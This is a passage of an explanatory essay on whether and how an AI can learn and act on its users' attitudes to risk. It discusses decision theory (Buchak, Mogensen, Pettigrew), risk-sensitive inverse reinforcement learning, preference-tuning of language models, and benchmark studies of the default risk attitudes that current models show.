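Aggregation also fails if a run of early losses forces someone to stop betting. Someone with only $100, who has to stop when it is gone, has a 62% chance of losing everything within the 100 bets, although every bet is favourable. With $1,000 the chance is below 1%. The designer of an AI for people with little money can't assume that they will be able to keep betting long enough for their average result to get close to the expected value. Buchak makes a similar point about one-off choices that could end in catastrophe, where differences in people's caution matter most.

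In Thoma's argument the gains and losses may also fall on different people. If 100 users who square probabilities each take one bet, together they almost certainly gain money, but about half of them lose $100, and every one of them would have refused the bet. The total favours the designer's choice, but being one of many users doesn't improve anyone's own odds. Thoma accepts this and says that a cautious user would not endorse the risk-neutral design.

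When the bets are for money, the users could solve the problem by pooling their winnings. Each would then own a hundredth of the total, which is worth about $41.50 to someone who squares probabilities, compared with −$25 for a single bet held alone. An AI that arranged the pooling could be risk-neutral with every user's approval.

Nobody can pool lives, but the rescue example gives another reason to be risk-neutral. The coordinator is the cautious one, but the four victims are the people in danger. Someone equally likely to be any of them would have a one-in-four chance of surviving if the team always chose the certain rescue, and a three-in-eight chance if it always chose the other. They either live or die, so however cautious they are, they want the higher chance. By the same reasoning, someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or either person in the other car would want the self-driving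 car to change lanes.

This supports Thoma's conclusion for rescue centres and cars better than the total does, because it holds even for a single emergency. It doesn't apply to the two patients who had to choose between medication and surgery. Each patient faced three possible outcomes of their own, so their caution affected which treatment was better for them. Even if operating on all of a thousand such patients would produce the most utility, that is no reason to operate on one who would rather not take the risk.

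### When the person's attitude is unknown

An AI may have to choose for a patient who is unconscious and has left no instructions. For such cases, Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, under which a chooser who doesn't know the person's attitude to risk should assume that the person is as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She suggests, very tentatively, that the limit of reasonable caution is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. The example principal cares three times as much. Buchak considers it unreasonable to care only about the worst case, because that gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

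She argues that nobody could then complain that the choice was too risky. Suppose a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs every passenger's permission to drive without fixing them, but needs no permission to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. Tastes differ from attitudes to risk in having no default, so someone buying ice cream for a friend may guess between chocolate and vanilla.

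Buchak admits she doesn't know why people would be entitled to complain about a risk but not about a missed opportunity. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that missed opportunities give no grounds for complaint. A client whose financial planner was too cautious has lost a chance at something they value. Treating that loss as less serious than an equal loss of money they already had is itself a cautious attitude, so it can't justify making caution the default.

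Under Buchak's rule, the unconscious patient gets medication. If that patient maximizes expected utility, this mistake leaves them 1.6 worse off than surgery would, on a scale where full recovery is worth 10. Operating by mistake would leave a patient who squares probabilities only 0.2 worse off, and the most cautious reasonable patient about 1. So an AI aiming to keep the average loss from its mistakes low would operate, unless very cautious patients are much more common than the others.

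Buchak could reply that the rule is about what the AI can justify to this patient, not about average mistakes. But a patient who wakes up with stable symptoms and learns that they missed a 70% chance of recovery can reasonably ask for a justification too. The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because being late does so little harm. When caution means giving up a lot, the default needs a better defence than Buchak gives it.

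She makes an exception when there is good evidence about what the person would want, and allows the AI to act on it, though she isn't sure whether the typical attitude of people of the same age or nationality is good enough evidence. An AI with records of how thousands of similar patients chose would often have better evidence than a stranger at the bedside, so it would rely on the default less.

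How people choose for one another doesn't supply a better rule. Experiments that compare choices for oneself with choices for others have generally found small average differences in risk-taking, and the direction depends on the kind of decision. An AI trained to imitate people choosing for others would therefore not learn a clear policy of caution or boldness.

### Combining the attitudes of a group

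Buchak applies her rule to climate policy, where the people most affected are not yet alive to say how cautious they are. In her simplified example, unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise a benefit of 500. Restrictions cut the chance of disaster to 1% but give up the benefit. The expected utility is −25 without restrictions and −100 with them, so a risk-neutral future person would prefer no restrictions. Under her rule with squared probabilities, the values are about −524 without restrictions and −199 with them, so restrictions are much better.

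That comparison treats future people as one person. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for individual attitudes cannot acceptably be extended to all such groups. The difficulty appears even with two people. Afryea and Beom-seok both have the example principal's preferences, and an AI can give them either of two pairs of Allais's options.

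| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea gets A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Beom-seok gets D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| Afryea gets B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Beom-seok gets C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Afryea prefers A to B and Beom-seok prefers D to C, so both would rather the AI choose A for Afryea and D for Beom-seok than B for Afryea and C for Beom-seok. Whichever ticket is drawn, the two pairs give the same prizes and differ at most in who receives which. If the AI adds the two people's utilities on each ticket and then applies a risk attitude to the totals, the pairs come out equal, however cautious that attitude is. If it first calculates what each option is worth to the person who gets it and then adds, the first pair is worth 1.02 and the second 1.0022. The order of the two steps makes no difference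 for people who maximize expected utility and agree on the probabilities.

Mogensen thinks that respect for the two people clearly favours the first pair. This seems right, because an AI that chose the second pair would overrule both of them without benefiting anyone. But the outcomes are equally good on every ticket, so someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to prefer the first pair. Respecting people's attitudes to risk therefore requires a moral reason beyond producing good results, such as their right to decide about their own lives.

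Pettigrew has defended the other order. He would average the risk functions of everyone affected, giving more weight to the cautious, and apply the result to total welfare. On this view, the AI has to justify its choice of a risk function to people, not each decision that follows from it. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, adds that utilitarians already face a similar problem when people reasonably hold different beliefs. For example, two people may each expect to win a bet against the other, although the bet can't make both of them richer. The point about utilitarians is fair, but Afryea and Beom-seok agree about every probability. An AI could hardly defend giving them the second pair by saying it had consulted their attitudes, since any other attitude would have allowed the same choice.

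In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that his method can also favour ending humanity early, if its survival might turn out very well or very badly and we are sufficiently cautious about total welfare. Many readers will conclude that one of the assumptions must be wrong, and Pettigrew doesn't say which.

Adding up what each option is worth to each person avoids that conclusion only because it gives no answer. To work out what a policy is worth to someone, the AI needs to know how well off they would be in every possible outcome. Mogensen argues that in an outcome where they are never born, they have no level of welfare, not even zero. The total welfare of the people who do exist is still defined, so an expected-utility maximizer can compare the policies. An AI that respects each person's caution can't compare them unless it assigns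 zero welfare to people who never exist, which Mogensen finds incredible, or considers only people who will exist whatever happens.

The last option is coherent, but it leaves out most of the people whom long-run policies affect. Restricting emissions changes where people live and work and whom they meet, and so over time which children are born. An AI advising on such restrictions could still recommend caution because a climate disaster would be terrible, but it could not claim to be deferring to the caution of the people who would suffer it.

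## Whether an AI can learn and follow such attitudes

An AI meant to act on its user's attitude to risk has to learn that attitude and then choose accordingly, often over many steps. Standard machine learning methods hinder both, because they usually treat people as risk-neutral when inferring what they want, and they make the AI risk-neutral when it acts.

### Inferring an attitude from behaviour

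In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to work out people's goals by watching them. It looks for a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, under which the person's behaviour earns a high total. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, early work favoured learning rewards over copying behaviour partly because rewards often describe it more compactly. More than one reward function always fits the behaviour, because adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving does not change which behaviour is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data rules such changes out.

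Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, criticize most of these methods for assuming that people maximize their expected total reward. An AI that assumes this builds any caution the person has into the rewards it infers. Take someone who values every dollar equally but squares probabilities. They find $25 as good as an even chance of $100, so the AI concludes that $25 is worth half as much to them as $100. It then expects them to be indifferent between a 75% chance of $100 and a coin toss that pays either $100 or $25, but they value the 75% chance at $56.25 and the toss at $43.75.

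Researchers began to correct this about a decade ago. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), which extends work by Majumdar and colleagues, assumes that people judge an uncertain cost by a coherent risk measure. Such a measure takes the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions, much as a maxmin principal takes the lowest expected utility. The method inferred both the costs and the risk measure from how people drove, and predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when their own car was in danger. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues sped up such learning by choosing situations likely to reveal the limits of the set of distributions. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ratliff and Mazumdar instead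 fitted a behavioural model of risk to observed choices, and tried this on a simulated ride-sharing passenger.

Coherent risk measures can represent someone who values every dollar equally and squares probabilities. They can't represent the inverse-S probability weighting that Tversky and Kahneman measured, because they always evaluate a gamble by the worst distribution in a set, and someone who buys lottery tickets doesn't always do that.

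Lazzati and Metelli assume the rewards are known and learn a person's utility for the total reward. They expect people to choose differently depending on what they have already earned. Someone who has €1,000 may give up a sure €50 for a chance of €150, while someone with nothing takes the €50. When they asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem, 10 gave answers that depended on their earnings so far. The sample is small and unusual, but it shows that a method that ignores earnings will misdescribe some people. Several utilities fit a person's behavior in a single environment, and these can recommend opposite actions elsewhere, so the AI needs to observe the person in varied situations. The method also assumes expected utility, so it cannot represent someone who chooses both A and D.

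### Learning a weighting function from noisy answers

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) describes an AI that learns a person's weighting function. The AI starts with a finite list of candidate functions and asks the person to choose between two gambles. After each answer, it raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the others. It then usually asks the question that best separates the two most probable candidates.

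Suppose the candidates are a person who uses probabilities as they are, one who squares them and one who raises them to the fourth power. With a moderate learning rate, two answers change the AI's probabilities for these candidates as follows.

| | Accurate | Squared | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The person prefers $30 to an even chance of $100 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
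| The person prefers an even chance of $100 to $10 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Liu and his co-authors prove that the probability of the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast if it is on the list and, on every question, the person is more likely than not, by some fixed margin, to pick the option it favours. This covers random slips, but not people who reliably pick the wrong option because a gamble is hard to evaluate.

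The method also has difficulty with fine distinctions. The most one question can help to tell two candidates apart falls with the square of the distance between their functions. Exponents of 1.8 and 2 give weights that differ by at most 0.039, compared with 0.25 for exponents of 1 and 2, so one question can help at most about a fortieth as much. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend candidates that are well apart, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive. Candidates that far apart don't help the patient whose treatment depended on whether their exponent was 1.8 or 2.

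The method is also limited because it weights amounts of money, with no separate measure of utility. The example principal finds a 70.7% chance of $5 million as good as a sure $1 million. If $5 million counts as five times as good as $1 million, the 70.7% chance must have a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, which implies an exponent of about 4.6. An AI that applied this exponent to small sums would value an even chance of $100 at $4, but the principal would value it at $25 if their utility rises evenly over such sums. Asking Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off questions first could supply the missing utility.

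### What to ask the user

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any formal theory of risk describes individuals well enough for an AI to build on, because the same person may fit different theories at different times. They compare several sources of data about a user's attitude to risk.

One method is the price list, which asks people to choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each row. In a widely used version with ten rows, the safer lottery pays $2 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rises from 10% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth row. Someone who values every dollar equally but squares probabilities switches in the seventh, and so does someone who uses probabilities accurately but whose utility is the square root of the money. The last two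 people therefore make the same choices on this list, even though no ordinary utility function fits the choices that the person who squares probabilities would make among lotteries in general.

Clatterbuck and her co-authors have other complaints. Long lists are tiring, and people's answers may depend on the order of the rows. Choosing between two lotteries at a time is easier, but the AI then has to estimate the attitude statistically. Answers about imaginary money are also a poor guide to behaviour. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more cautious with real money, and their caution grew with the stakes only when the money was real. Different methods even give different answers about which of two people is more cautious.

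Records of what the user has done are more relevant, particularly when they include the options the user turned down. A trading app might show every share price available that day. But the user may never have looked at most of those shares, so the AI could wrongly infer that the user turned them down.

Asking people how willing they are to take risks measures their risk attitudes fairly well. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers to this question predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. The survey also asked about areas such as driving, health and money, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation in the answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest placing users in one of five broad classes according to their answer on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI might get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and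 the boldest one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour in each area of life, since someone who is relaxed about flights may be cautious about their pension.

This is a sensible way to plan a trip, but a class is too coarse for a choice like A or B. Two users who both answer 3 may disagree about that choice, one because extra money means little to them and the other because they won't risk a sure million. For a decision that large, the AI needs to ask about the decision itself.

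### Training language models to match a user

Developers could also build the attitude into a language model. A common technique, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) labels personas as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and trains the model to favour statements that fit the label. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) instead trains models to follow specific utility functions with different degrees of risk aversion. On problems they had not seen, the trained models mostly chose the option with the highest expected utility under these functions. For functions in which caution about a given sum doesn't depend on wealth, direct preference optimization did much better than training on correct answers alone. But all the functions used are expected-utility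 functions, so a model that learned one perfectly would still never choose both A and D.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a rank-dependent attitude. It trains one model that users or developers can set to different levels of conditional value at risk, a rank-dependent measure that averages only the worst results, such as the worst tenth, and gives the better ones no weight. The single model nearly matched separate models trained for each level. Setting the level through the model's internal parameters controlled it more reliably than describing it in the prompt, so asking a model to "be careful" may not be the best way to make it careful. Someone still has to find out which level suits the user.

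### Why a sum of rewards is not enough

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI receives a reward after each action and learns to maximize the expected total, usually giving later rewards less weight. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether designers could make such an AI cautious just by changing the rewards. For example, designers might want it to prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Expected utility theory can easily produce this preference by averaging the square roots of the totals, for instance, instead of the totals themselves.

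Skalse and Abate prove that changing the rewards for individual steps can't change an AI's attitude to risk without also changing how it ranks possible courses of events. If the new rewards keep that ranking, the new total must equal the old total multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the AI ranks gambles exactly as before. The proof assumes that each step counts for at least half as much as the one before, which is nearly always true in practice. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the AI has already gained, and the reward for a step doesn't take this into account.

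There are exceptions. If the AI can reach each final situation by only one route, that situation determines the total, so designers can reward it however they like. But they would need to know the environment in detail, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in other environments.

A rank-dependent goal is even harder to express through rewards. Even if designers could assign any reward to each final sum, the AI would be maximizing an expected utility, which never leads to both A and D. Designers could instead reward choosing A in one situation and D in the other, because suitable rewards can make any single fixed policy the best one. But Skalse and Abate want rewards that also rank the other policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best policy. A list of rewarded answers also doesn't determine what the AI should do with the next gamble.

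If the principal chooses A because they mind missed chances, another result by the same researchers is relevant. Some tasks depend on what could have happened as well as on what did, such as "always be able to return to the start". Ordinary rewards can express such a task in any one environment, but almost never in all environments at once. Likewise, the disappointment of winning nothing depends on the chances in each new gamble, so no fixed reward for winning nothing is right for every gamble.

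### Planning over the whole distribution

Many planning methods find the best choice at the last step, treat its value as fixed and work backwards. This works for expected utility because the independence axiom guarantees that the best choice in one branch doesn't depend on the other branches. Suppose a user squares probabilities, values every dollar equally and can take Samuelson's bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, up to three times in a row.

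| Plan | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| Refuse every bet | $0 |
| Take one bet | −$25 |
| Take all three bets | +$9.38 |
| Bet until the first win, up to three times | +$10.94 |

An AI that reasons backwards from the last bet refuses the third, since a single bet is worth −$25 whatever has happened so far. The second bet is then effectively the last, so the AI refuses it too, and then the first. The user gets none of the bets, even though they would have liked the series.

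The best plan in the table depends on past results, because it stops after a win and continues after a loss. If the utility depends on total gains, the AI can handle this by recording the running total as part of its situation and counting the utility only at the end. Backward planning then works again. Lazzati and Metelli use this method, but they round the totals to keep the calculation manageable, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

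The running total isn't enough for a weighting function. The example principal's plan to turn down the lottery L depended on the 89% chance of winning $1 million without having to choose. When the choice comes up, the running total is zero and doesn't record that chance.

The AI can instead compare whole plans by the range of results they produce. The three bets have eight equally likely sequences of wins and losses. For each plan, the AI lists the result under each sequence, sorts the results from worst to best, and multiplies them by weights of 15/64, 13/64 and so on down to 1/64. The sums are the values in the table. For larger problems, Liu and colleagues train one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the full range of costs that might follow. They apply the weighting function to that range and adjust the actions to improve the result.

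Their method judges risk separately within each scenario, which can make an AI respond better to changing conditions. But if the designers treat the choice between $1 million and L as a scenario of its own, the AI will abandon the principal's plan and take L.

### The attitudes language models already have

A language model that nobody has adjusted to its user will act on whatever attitude its training produced. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes in nine models from different developers. Each model chose repeatedly between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15. A model that takes the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but not over a sure 10 has a certainty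 equivalent of about 9.5, which is as close to risk-neutral as the test can show.

Successive OpenAI models moved towards that point. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The later models were also less sensitive to wording and to the order of the options. Mikaelson and her co-authors suggest that the two changes have the same cause, because a model that just calculates averages will give the same answer however someone phrases the question.

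Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Its certainty equivalent was 7.98 when it had to estimate a human's preferences and choose for them, and 9.10 when it chose for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9.50 in both cases. Opus 5 was also strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, including managing a pension fund and deciding how much autonomy an AI should have. When the same question was repeated, its answers varied more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens against 0.03. One sentence in the study calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its higher standard deviation means it was less stable.

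Models that were risk-neutral over tokens were not always risk-neutral over large sums. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about gambles with an average payoff of $10, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid risk when it was $10 million. Opus 5 gave up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. A user therefore couldn't reliably predict how an AI would handle their savings by testing it on small investments.

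When the older models passed up the option with the higher average, most of them had worked out the average correctly and then given more weight to the details of the scenario, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their caution. Newer models mention those details less. In a sample of choices that did follow the average, the share of GPT replies that ignored the scenario rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. These figures describe the reasoning the models wrote, which may not be what produced their choices.

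These results suggest that a cautious user can't rely on an AI to pick up their caution from context. But nobody had told the risk-neutral models how cautious the human was, so the tests show only what models do by default and leave open how well the same models would follow an attitude that the user had spelled out.

They also can't show whether a model weights probabilities, because every gamble had even odds. Opus 5's figure of 7.98 fits a model that values every token equally and raises probabilities to the power of about 1.33. It fits just as well with a model that uses probabilities accurately and whose utility is tokens raised to the power of about 0.75. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish between these explanations, and that rare, extreme outcomes, which may matter most for safety, need separate tests.

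*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on problems that resemble Kahneman and Tversky's but use different odds, so that models couldn't just repeat remembered answers. Leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost as an AI maximizing average payoffs would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the problems were ones on which people tend not to choose the highest average payoff. Conversational models also chose very differently when they saw a list of past results instead of stated odds. Since real decisions seldom come with stated odds, answers to textbook lotteries may be a poor guide to what such a model would do at work.

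In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models, which included small open-weight ones such as Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1, nearly always preferred a known even chance to an urn with unknown contents. This is far stronger than ordinary human ambiguity aversion, and would poorly serve a user who doesn't mind unknown odds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely passed its tests of axioms such as completeness, but did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Allais's choices violate a different axiom, so the result doesn't show whether models would make those choices.

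A model that maximized average payoffs would choose B and D, because B pays $1.39 million on average and A pays $1 million. A model that chose A would be giving up 28% of B's average payoff for certainty. No model that Mikaelson and colleagues tested on large sums gave up more than about 24%, even at $10 million, although those gambles were less lopsided than B. If the example principal let one of these models choose without saying how they feel about risk, the model would probably choose B.
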